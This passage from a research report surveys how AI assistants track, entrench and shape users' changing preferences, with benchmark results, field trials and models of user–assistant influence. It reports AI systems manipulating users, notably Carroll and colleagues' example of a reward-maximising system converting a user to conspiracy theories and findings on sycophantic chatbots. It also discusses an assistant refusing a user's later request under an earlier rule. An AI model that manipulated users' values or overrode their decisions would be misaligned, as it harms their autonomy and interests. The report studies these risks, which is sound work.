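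How often models' errors consist of choosing the old preference also depends on which model wrote the questions. The share was 38.2% on questions from OpenAI's o3, 25.7% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 24.6% on those from Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash together wrote three-quarters of the test, so on most of it, the average model was about as likely to choose the old preference as any other wrong reply.

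The evidence is stronger for two newer models, which Li and colleagues tested on 200 questions about changed preferences. Answers based on the old preference made up 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's. To find the cause, they cut each history down to the conversations that showed the old preference, mentioned the event or showed the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

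| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing about 95% of the text didn't help either model, so trouble finding the right conversations can't explain most of their errors. Having the user state the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. Some of Gemini's gain may be accidental, because adding an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox raised its score by 4.6 points on nearly the same questions. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user stated the change, so it also has trouble using that information.

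Repeated evidence didn't reliably help the original 25 models either. In about two-thirds of histories, the new preference came up more often than the old one. On questions from o3, the models were right 20.8% of the time in those histories and 34.4% of the time when the old preference came up more often. The models also did worse on questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the new preference came up more often, but slightly better on questions from Gemini 3 Flash. So a designer can't assume that a model reading a long history will add up the evidence as a Kalman filter would.

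### What a search misses

Searching the history for relevant passages made the results worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences with the full history, but 40% to 43% with only ten retrieved turns. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of the same size (22.1%). This makes sense because a conversation about a restaurant fire, for example, shares few words with a request for encouragement before a debate.

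The two newer models scored lower when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations than when they read those conversations directly. They had been told to record any preference that had changed and why, but GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% from its notes and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0%.

A search can also return an outdated memory. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a memory can stay relevant to a question after it stops being true. It proposes a memory system for long-running agents that tracks which memories depend on others, so that when one changes, the system re-checks related ones, such as restaurant suggestions and commuting habits. The system keeps the old versions as history.

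*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make such connections by asking three kinds of question about each of 400 scenarios. In one scenario, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. The researchers also built CUPMem, a memory system that checks old beliefs whenever new information arrives. It checks beliefs about related parts of the user's life as well as the subject of the new information, and marks each belief as current, outdated, replaced or unknown.

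| Kind of question | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 80.5% | 90.0% |
| Takes the old belief for granted | Plan maintenance for the bike the user rides daily | 22.0% | 76.5% |
| Asks for help that depends on the change | Suggest a commute for this week | 63.0% | 37.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the existing systems, at 55.2%, and CUPMem scored 68.0%. But CUPMem did worse on the practical requests, which are closest to ordinary use. It runs on GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model that scored only about 6% on those requests without CUPMem, so the same design might do better with a current model.

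Low scores on the second kind of question are less worrying than they look. If Ruth herself asked for a maintenance plan for the bike she rides every day, that would be good evidence that her leg had healed. An assistant that told her she no longer cycled would be trusting an old inference over what she had just said.

Memory systems probably most need to improve at checking old notes against new information. When new information arrived in LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, the old belief was among the top three notes retrieved in 60.5% of cases. The system flagged only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

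### Noticing a change and acting on it

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that order deliveries, arrange local services and book travel for 56 simulated users. The users gain, lose or change preferences between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50.3% of tasks with the full history, 45.4% with notes it managed itself and 43.0% with retrieved records. Average scores generally fell as each user's history grew.

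Claude models averaged 27.4% on tasks that required the agent to find out a missing detail before acting, compared with 46.0% on ordinary personalised tasks. Even when given each user's true preferences, they reached only 51.2%. An assistant with a perfectly up-to-date user model could still fail often, so we can't conclude from a low score on a task like this that its user model is out of date.

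In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), annotators in five languages chose between replies that handled a user's preference in different ways. When the preference was settled, they chose the reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. When later remarks had put the preference in doubt, they chose that reply only 8.5% of the time, and mostly chose replies that checked whether the preference still held, asked for more information or offered options. Even after new evidence had overturned the preference, they chose a reply that simply adopted the new one only 26.2% of the time, and chose one of those three more cautious approaches 67.6% of the time.

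Eight language models still acted directly on a user's stated preference in 59% of replies when that preference was in doubt, and in 52% after it had been revised. When they only had to pick from four written replies, two of them suitable, they chose a suitable one more than 80% of the time. When the researchers told them which approach to use, they followed it 95% of the time. A designer could therefore try adding a separate step that decides whether to act, check or ask, and passes that decision to the model that writes the reply.

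### Changes that reverse, and changes that never happened

If an assistant deletes "cycles to work" when a user breaks a leg, it will have to learn the preference again after the leg heals. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test called PersonaMem-Evo, in which preferences change several times. One user likes strenuous hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and later enjoys gentle trail walks. Answering questions about such sequences requires a median of six pieces of evidence from the history. Agents averaged 39.6% accuracy across EvoArena, which also covers changing software and computer workflows. Keeping a log of what each memory update replaced, and why, raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average.

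Models can also fail to follow preferences that haven't changed. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RealPref, which keeps 1,300 preferences fixed and varies how users express them. Models followed preferences less well when users had only implied them, when the history was longer, and when the models had to apply the reason behind a preference to a new situation. Putting most of the unrelated chat after the user's remarks, instead of among them, lowered scores further even though the total length was the same. An assistant can therefore neglect a current preference because the user hasn't mentioned it lately, and an observer could mistake this for a failure to keep up with change.

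The opposite error is to revise the user model without good reason. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested for this by including conversations that gave the user no new evidence for changing their mind. It reports a tradeoff in which GPT-4o was best at following real changes but poor at resisting false ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the reverse. However, the measure of resistance is doubtful because its formula, taken literally, gives a perfect score whenever the user's view stays exactly the same, no matter how far the model's estimate moves.

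Another of their measures, which is easier to interpret, is how often the estimate moved when there was new evidence minus how often it moved when there was none. With access to past conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants, but a test that penalizes changes made without new evidence is still valuable.

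### How long the delay lasts

Neither a longer history nor a shorter wait before asking about a preference is enough by itself to bring the user model up to date. When Li and colleagues asked about preferences within two weeks of the user last expressing them, the gap between changed and unchanged preferences grew to 5.7 points.

The unlearning delay therefore depends on when the user mentions an event, whether the assistant connects it to the right preferences, and when it next has a chance to check them. Suppose Ruth books one train a month, and news of her pay rise increases the chance that she now prefers faster trains from 5% to 20%. Using the earlier figures for how reliable choices and answers are, an assistant that asks at her July booking whether she now prefers faster trains can be 83% sure if she says yes. If it notices the pay rise but only observes her bookings, it can be 89%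 sure after she chooses a second faster train in August. If it misses the pay rise, it can be 91% sure after she chooses a third in September.

Users can remove most of this delay by stating the change themselves. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of whether assistants remember how people like to work with them, the user ends each event by stating the new rule in their own words. This works for complaints about the assistant's behaviour, because the user has just seen the problem. People are less likely to mention other changes, such as feeling differently about trains after a pay rise.

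### Presuming too much

An assistant that looks for life events can also wrongly assume that they changed the user's preferences. In another HorizonBench example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks. Many real chief executives would want someone to question their thinking even more after taking the job. In the human study by Li and colleagues, large changes followed fewer than a fifth of events.

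Tests can reward a system for discarding old beliefs too readily. STALE has no penalty for this, because every scenario contains a real change. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The system is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could be on holiday. HorizonBench is better in this respect, because 41% of its questions concern preferences that haven't changed.

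Telling a model to be more careful can cause the same problem. When Dey and colleagues gave models examples of how to handle uncertain and revised preferences, the share of suitable replies rose by 4.7 points for revised preferences but fell by 3.4 points for settled ones. Leaving aside the uncertain cases, the examples would help overall only if more than 42% of replies involved a revised preference, and for most users the proportion is probably far lower.

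An event should therefore prompt the assistant to recheck only the preferences it plausibly affects. If Ruth gets promoted to ward manager, the assistant could show her a faster train beside the cheapest one, but it shouldn't assume that she has stopped caring about waste. If a doctor diagnoses her with type 2 diabetes, the assistant should check what she can eat before planning her meals. But it shouldn't infer from the diagnosis that she no longer likes baking for her colleagues or that she wants gentler answers. If it acted on those assumptions without telling her, she might never learn why it had stopped suggesting cakes.

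Privacy settings can make it harder to tell when a preference is out of date. By default, Claude could keep a note that Ruth loves baking but leave out the diagnosis that makes some recipes unsuitable for her. A system that doesn't store health information could still flag her food preferences for checking without recording why.

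## Can an assistant make a passing preference last, or change the values it is learning?

If an assistant wrongly stops suggesting cakes, Ruth will probably bake fewer of them, and its records will then seem to confirm that she has lost interest.

Suppose she picks a quick dinner three times during a run of late shifts in February. The assistant stores those choices and suggests more quick dinners. When the late shifts end, she has no preference between quick and slow dinners and picks at random from whatever it lists. If the assistant started with a prior equivalent to one choice of each kind, its tally is four quick to one slow. It fills its lists in the same proportion, so she picks a quick dinner 80% of the time. The assistant adds each pick to the tally, and the expected share of quick dinners stays at 80% however long this continues.

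Meanwhile, the assistant's predictions improve. With an evenly mixed list, it would have been right half the time by always predicting a quick dinner. Now it is right 80% of the time because it has limited what she can choose. If she liked slow dinners better, her choices would gradually correct the list, but only one suggestion in five would let her show that preference.

So far, only Ruth's behaviour has lasted. Entrenchment occurs when serving a learned preference makes the preference itself last longer than it otherwise would. After a year of quick dinners, Ruth might want one even on a free evening. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain to begin with. Familiarity can have a similar effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*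 (2022) cites an experiment in which each extra exposure to a product raised people's liking for it by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

The feedback loop is probably stronger when an agent chooses for the user. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed, 50 times for each of 1,000 users. Compared with picking from each pair at random, an agent with a profile of the user narrowed the range of topics by 0.31 standard deviations, and one without a profile narrowed it by 0.21. Random picking is a demanding baseline, since any consistent taste will narrow the range. In their second study, people chose films, books or podcasts for themselves from a catalogue of 150. Personalising the order of the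 items did not significantly change the variety of their choices. Ruth is therefore safer browsing a long list than having an agent order dinner for her.

### A model in which the user follows the assistant

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe this influence with two equations:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

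V is the user's values, M is the assistant's model of them, and E is the values that would best suit her present circumstances. The assistant learns from the user, moving M toward V at rate λ, while its answers pull V toward M with strength α. The user also learns directly from her circumstances, which moves V toward E at rate w.

Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed v. Eventually the user and the assistant change at that speed too, each trailing by a fixed distance. The assistant closes a share λ of its gap at each step, so it needs a gap of v/λ to keep moving at speed v. The user's circumstances pull her forward by w times her lag, and the assistant holds her back by α times v/λ. For her to move at speed v, her lag must be

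v(α + λ)/(λw)

This table uses the paper's default values for α and w, which are 0.1 and 0.05. They are assumptions, not measurements of real users.

| Update rate λ | Assistant's lag behind the user | User's lag behind her circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100v | 220v |
| 0.1 | 10v | 40v |
| 0.5 | 2v | 24v |
| No AI influence | – | 20v |

If each step is a day, a lag of 40v means that Ruth's values suit her circumstances of 40 days ago. Fast updating does better in the model because the assistant always pulls Ruth toward her past values, and with faster updating those values are more recent. The pull still does harm even then, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that total error always rises with α under steady change.

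The assistant's own lag, v/λ, doesn't depend on α. If α rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while λ stays at 0.1, Ruth's lag triples from 40v to 120v, but the assistant predicts her values exactly as well as before, so she has no reason to trust it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", in which people keep using an assistant that agrees with them after both have fallen behind changes in the world.

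The case for learning quickly is weaker outside the model, because real assistants observe a user's values with some error. Suppose each observation contains random noise as large as 50 steps of drift. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 then increases the assistant's typical error about the user from 13v to 27v, though it still leaves her closer to her circumstances, at 28v away instead of 41v. If the noise is as large as 200 steps of drift, the faster rate leaves her slightly further from her circumstances too, at 62v instead of 57v, because the assistant keeps pulling her toward its misreadings of her moods.

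The model also assumes that fitting in with one's circumstances is good. If Ruth's new colleagues bet heavily on football, her joining them would count in the model as successful adaptation. A slow assistant that kept reminding her of her thrift would count as slowing that adaptation, though she might be grateful for the reminders later. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that stronger alignment to old preferences could protect people from some harmful changes. They also propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user's values are far from those that suit her circumstances, but a real assistant would first need a way to know which values those are.

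### Evidence that systems change what people want

An assistant might make a passing preference last by storing it and then acting on it. The following experiments measured parts of this process, but none tested all of it.

About 900,000 Spotify users received podcast recommendations based either on their own music listening or on what was popular in their demographic group. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that the personalised recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.9% and made each person's listening 11.5% less varied. These effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Spotify also briefly removed the shelf that showed the recommendations, so most of the change seems to have depended on continued prompts from the app.

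A shift in political opinion on the social network X proved harder to reverse. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. Party identification didn't change in either group. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

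The two results may differ because Spotify's recommendations disappeared, whereas the accounts that people had followed on X kept supplying posts. An assistant's notes are more like the followed accounts, since they keep affecting answers until someone removes them or the system revises them.

Conversations with an AI can also change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The AI's share rose by 11.6 percentage points among people told to discuss personal matters and by 9.5 among those free to discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 among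 those given impersonal topics. This is good evidence that the content of the conversations, not just a month of using ChatGPT, caused the shift. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it doesn't show how long the shift lasted.

In two laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. Most of that gap came from the human conversations. The sample sizes imply that about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had preferred the AI beforehand, so the share preferring it rose by about two points in the first group and fell by about 17 in the second. Trying the less familiar option can therefore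 weaken a preference as well as strengthen one.

An assistant can have such effects without remembering past conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three kinds of chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of a sycophantic chatbot than among users of a neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also rated their real-world social interactions slightly lower (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. Repeated use alone may change how people see a chatbot, since people in every group in *Tailored to you* (2026) felt closer to the chatbot over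 successive sessions.

Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short AI dialogues designed to persuade reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. For subtler influences, such as how a system presents options, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) warns that effects are often much larger in academic studies than in large deployments, and can fade with repetition.

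### Which self should it serve?

A user's impulses can conflict with their considered judgments, and their behaviour mostly shows which one they acted on. Even an assistant that knew what a user wanted at every moment would have to decide which of those wants to follow. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models a platform that has data only on how much people use it. In the model, users can have long sessions that they get very little from, and a series of changes can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. Whether more engagement makes users better off depends on what the platform changed to get it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose a challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave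 the most objective advice.

Asking Ruth what she will want later doesn't settle the matter either. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave the name projection bias to people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. A simple version of their model is

predicted liking = (1 − p) × actual future liking + p × present liking

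where p is the strength of the bias. On the evening of her bad shift, Ruth might rate blunt answers at 9 out of 10, though by the next morning she would rate them at 3. If p is 0.5, she predicts a rating of 6 and agrees that the assistant should always be blunt. She would be answering sincerely, and the assistant would be wrong to treat her answer as a considered view of her future.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it will be like until they have it, and it changes what they care about. Having a child is a standard example. If Ruth asks whether to have one, an assistant that reasons from her record of thrift will find many reasons against it. But she might care about different things afterwards, and neither she nor the assistant can know that in advance.

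The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a choice should reflect the values of a person's past, present and future selves, each with some weight. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to save her pay rise or spend it on comfort. Her past self rates saving at 8 and comfort at 2, her present self rates both at 5, and her future self will probably rate saving at 2 and comfort at 8. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, comfort scores 5.3 and saving 4.7. If the past and future weights are swapped, so are the scores. Tomašev and colleagues note that an assistant that learns only from history gives its user's future self no weight. But giving the future self more weight raises another problem, because the assistant can influence what that self will value. For example, if it praised comfortable trains for a year, Ruth's future self might rate comfort higher.

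*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could reward manipulation. In its example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it makes him enjoy them, so each later exposure scores +100. The total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's moment-to-moment satisfaction will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

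They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts, and find a serious problem with each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores everything the user objected to along the way |
| The user's at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| That of the person the user would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping the user to improve on that path |
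| The user's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how the user changes | May allow little except doing nothing |
| The user's immediate reaction | Can favour clickbait |
| That of one version of the user, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| That of every version the user could become, none of whom may end up worse off than if the AI did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

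Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule is best in every case. They are somewhat reassured that people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

### The charge of paternalism

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides an adult's decision about what she eats.

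One reply is that Alice made the rule herself because she expected to be tempted. That is a good reason to remind her of it, and perhaps to delay briefly if she agreed to that in advance, but it is not a good reason to refuse indefinitely, because Alice is as much herself when she cancels the rule as when she made it. The reply also doesn't cover rules that the assistant inferred. If Alice had only ordered salads for a month, she would not have authorized the assistant to refuse anything.

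Another reply is that no assistant can avoid influencing its user. Kanwal and Tran argue that every design makes some actions easier and others harder, and note that schools and public health services shape preferences deliberately. They would allow influence if the resulting changes are coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, if the person endorses them on reflection, and if they leave the person more able to act. The comparison with schools is limited, because a school answers to parents and the public, while a company may profit from whatever keeps people talking to its assistant. Endorsement is also a weak safeguard by itself. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly, and she then endorses the change even though it would once have horrified her.

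Both replies support informing Ruth, reminding her of her plans and changing the order of her options, but not hiding options or changing her tastes without telling her. For example, the assistant could list the cheapest train first and mention that she is saving for a holiday, as long as it still lists the faster train.

An assistant can be paternalistic by accident when it applies a remembered preference. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 questions where the user faced a choice that depended on their values. When memory contained a preference for short answers, between 3% and 38% of replies told the user which option to take without explaining the tradeoff. When users explicitly asked the model to keep things simple, 15% to 55% of replies did so. Those users knew what they had asked for, but a user who has forgotten a saved preference for brevity can't see why the assistant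 made the decision for her.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to record what the assistant offered along with what the user chose. In the dinner example, 80% of the suggestions were quick and Ruth picked quick dinners 80% of the time. Comparing the two figures would show that she had no preference. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about conversation, where a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies.

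Choices that the assistant prompted are usually weaker evidence of what a user prefers, but not always. Suppose the assistant lists the cheapest train first, and Ruth takes the top option out of convenience half the time. The other half of the time, she follows her preference in 85% of cases, as in the earlier train example. She will then book the cheapest train 92.5% of the time if she still prefers it and 57.5% of the time if she now prefers speed. Each such booking multiplies the odds that she still prefers it by only 1.6, instead of 5.67, so it provides about a quarter as much evidence as an unprompted choice. But if she scrolls past it to a faster train, the odds that her preference has changed rise by the full factor of 5.67, because convenience can't explain that choice. If the assistant books the cheapest train without asking, the booking is no evidence of her preference.

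Some variety in the suggestions lets the user show a change in preference, though it can work slowly. If the assistant splits a fifth of its dinner list evenly between quick dinners and others, and fills the rest according to its tally, Ruth's choices gradually bring the tally back toward half and half. But she would have to choose about 170 dinners to halve the excess of quick ones, or about 16 if half the list were split evenly. Variety works much better if the assistant also takes into account what it offered when it learns from her choices.

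Experiments modestly support showing users more variety. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform showed users content they might not otherwise have seen, and its recommender appears to have used their reactions to choose better matches afterwards. The changes were small, with celebrity content's share of recommendations rising by a relative 1.1% to 1.7% among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. Timing may matter too. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), a language model standing in for users preferred lists with exploratory items 61% to 73% of the time when the system had 50 past interactions, but preferred lists without them 52% to 62% of the time when the system had only ten. An assistant could therefore learn the basics first and add variety later, before its model of the user becomes too fixed.

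For emotional support, variety has to include other people. Shi and colleagues suggest an assistant could encourage users to contact supportive people in their lives when a conversation becomes emotional.

Periodic review lets the user directly correct the assistant's estimate of her values, but seeing that estimate can bias her answer. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments on how predicted ratings affect what people like. Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* describes experiments in which volunteers rated jokes after seeing a system's rating, and an exact number biased them more than a thumbs up or a row of stars. So the assistant should ask Ruth how much she cares about saving money before showing her its note that she does.

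Carroll and colleagues identify a harder problem, that someone whose preferences have already changed under the system's influence may confirm the new ones. Once Bob enjoys conspiracy theories, he will ask for more. A review could make such a change easier to notice by including what the user said before the assistant began acting on a preference. It should take place on an ordinary day, because of projection bias. It should also list what the assistant has stopped suggesting, since Ruth is unlikely to complain that cakes are missing if she has forgotten she used to bake them.

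## How can alignment with one person be measured over months?

In a review, Ruth can say whether she endorses what her assistant has learned. A company choosing an update rate needs to know how well the assistant serves thousands of people like her, and whether it serves them better in June than in January. Satisfaction ratings, retention rates and recall test scores are the easiest measures to collect, but all three can improve while personal alignment stays the same or gets worse.

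### Recall, satisfaction and retention

In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), 40 people talked to an AI diary companion over four months. The software randomly chose one of seven memory settings for each of 1,872 sessions, ranging from only a summary of past conversations to the summary plus the full history. Accuracy on standard recall tests was 19.7% with the summary alone and 70.1% with the full history. Average satisfaction under every setting was within 0.06 standard deviations of its level with the summary alone. Because all seven settings included the summary, the study shows that extra memory didn't make people more satisfied, but it doesn't show that memory is useless.

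One reason is that the model often failed to use what it could recall. Sumida and colleagues found 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation. Given the full history, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts involved, but it mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its replies. A good reply needn't repeat every fact, but only 22% of the replies showed any memory of the topic.

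Satisfaction ratings have problems too. Nine of the 40 diary users gave almost the same rating every time. Users can also reward faults with higher ratings. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset to return and compare four models. Each extra point for sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100, even after the researchers allowed for length and other traits. Behaviour was no better a guide, since the model a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

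People may also keep coming back to something they like less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to warmer or colder chatbots for four weeks. The warmer ones began 11 points ahead on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were, but their lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Users' sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, mostly in the final week. Meanwhile, 23% of participants became more attached to their chatbot while liking it less. The warmer chatbots had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. A company that counted returning users could mistake this attachment for evidence that it was serving them well.

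### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment from September 2026, tested the effects of personalisation directly. For 15 to 20 minutes a day over five consecutive days, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on assigned topics, such as setting boundaries. The researchers randomly gave each person a chatbot with no memory, one that received summaries of their earlier sessions, or one that received a description based on a long intake survey about their life and personality. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as clearly more tailored to them than the one with no memory.

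| Outcome | Change during the study | Difference made by personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose | None found |
| Perceived competence and usefulness | Rose | None found |
| Appropriateness of replies | Steady | None found |
| Willingness to take its advice | Rose | Started lower in both personalised groups; the survey group then caught up |
| How much users thought they disclosed | Rose | None found |
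| Personal disclosures counted in their messages | Rose | Rose faster with memory |
| Comfort asking other people for advice | Fell with no memory and with accumulated memory | Did not fall in the survey group |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | Rose | Ended lower in both personalised groups |
| Suggestions accepted in a final task | Measured once | No more impossible ones accepted; the memory group accepted more plausible ones |
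| Regret, creepiness, liking for the chatbot, confidence in oneself | Not the main comparison | None found |

The results on advice, counted disclosures and plausible suggestions are tentative because they came from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of outcomes tested. The survey group was clearly more comfortable asking experts for advice, but the difference for friends was borderline. The lower willingness to take advice was already present after the first session, when the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, so remembering too much can't have caused it. That chatbot did have instructions to personalise its replies, which may have put people off.

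The group without memory matters most for measuring alignment, because its members also came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, by about 0.14 or 0.15 points a session. If the researchers had tested only the chatbot with memory, they might have concluded that it was getting to know people. Every group used a chatbot, so the shared rise could come partly from answering the same questions five days in a row. The researchers also didn't measure whether the chatbot's picture of each person was correct, and five days is too short to see how it would handle drift.

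### The longest trials so far

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a companion agent called PAIR for 14 days. Users described events in their day, and PAIR estimated their mood and talked them through it. Over 1,093 sessions, the average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

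The agent's estimates of how good or bad people felt didn't become reliably more accurate, and their accuracy had almost no correlation with how well people felt understood. Meanwhile, users' messages became about 4% shorter each day, and nine of the 19 users described adapting what they wrote to suit the agent. One couldn't tell whether the model had improved or "I interacted with it better". Without a comparison group, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the agent's memory from that of users' adaptation.

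Short trials are common even for systems meant for long-term use. Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025) tested theirs with users for five days in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory*. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research to support a minimum trial length of four weeks, so that effects that rise and then fall have time to appear. *HiMe* (2026) describes a two-month trial in which nine people used a health agent. They gave their lowest rating, 4.00 out of 5, to how well its personalised plans fitted them, and a few found the plans slow to adapt when their routines changed.

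Sumida and colleagues spent four months following people who used an assistant with memory, longer than any of the other researchers did. The memory setting changed from session to session, so their trial can't show how people would fare after four months with one kind of memory.

*PRISM-X* spans two years, but no assistant was learning about the participants during that time. Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence that broad preferences about an assistant's answers can last. The 92% figure may overstate their stability, because people readily agree with their own words, and 47% edited what they had written when given the chance.

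### A six-month evaluation

Suppose a company randomly divides volunteers into two groups for six months. In one group, the assistant learns about its users and acts on what it learns. In the other, it builds the same kind of user model but never uses it in an answer.

The evaluation starts with baseline ratings, before either assistant has learned anything. In a separate survey, Ruth chooses between pairs of answers, trains and dinners, and rates how much she cares about saving money. She answers the same questions again a few days later, so the researchers can measure the random variation in her answers. She then repeats the survey every month. The 13-week surveys by Li and colleagues are a good template, partly because participants also forecast their own ratings. If Ruth's January forecast of what she will want in June is more accurate than the assistant's prediction in May, the assistant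 hasn't learned much.

Next, the assistant records its predictions before the user chooses. When Ruth is about to book a train, it saves which one it expects her to pick and how sure it is, without showing her. It also saves two simple guesses, the average user's choice and her own last choice. The assistant's predictions should be right more often than either guess. About 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. If only 70% are, it isn't safe to let the assistant make purchases whenever it is 90% sure. Some of her choices should come from neutral lists, to avoid the feedback loop in the quick-dinner example.

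The company also turns memory off for random periods. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that when an assistant doesn't use a memory, nobody sees how it would have answered with it. Withholding memories at random can show whether they help. In the group with working memory, the assistant could answer without its notes for one random week in every four, while still recording new ones. A whole week gives Ruth time to notice whether she has to repeat herself. The assistant should keep using information about allergies and other safety matters throughout. Ruth would agree to these weeks in advance without knowing their dates, though she would probably notice when memory was off. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated their chatbot's memory of them at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it didn't.

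Ruth answers a short survey within a few days of a life event, such as her pay rise in June, and again a month later. The survey covers preferences the event might affect, such as those about trains, and some it probably wouldn't, such as whether she likes spicy food. People whose planned event fell through, or who had no event, answer the same questions for comparison. Unlike in benchmarks of outdated preferences, only the user's own answers can show when her preferences changed. The unlearning delay is therefore the time between Ruth's first changed answers and the assistant's first changed predictions.

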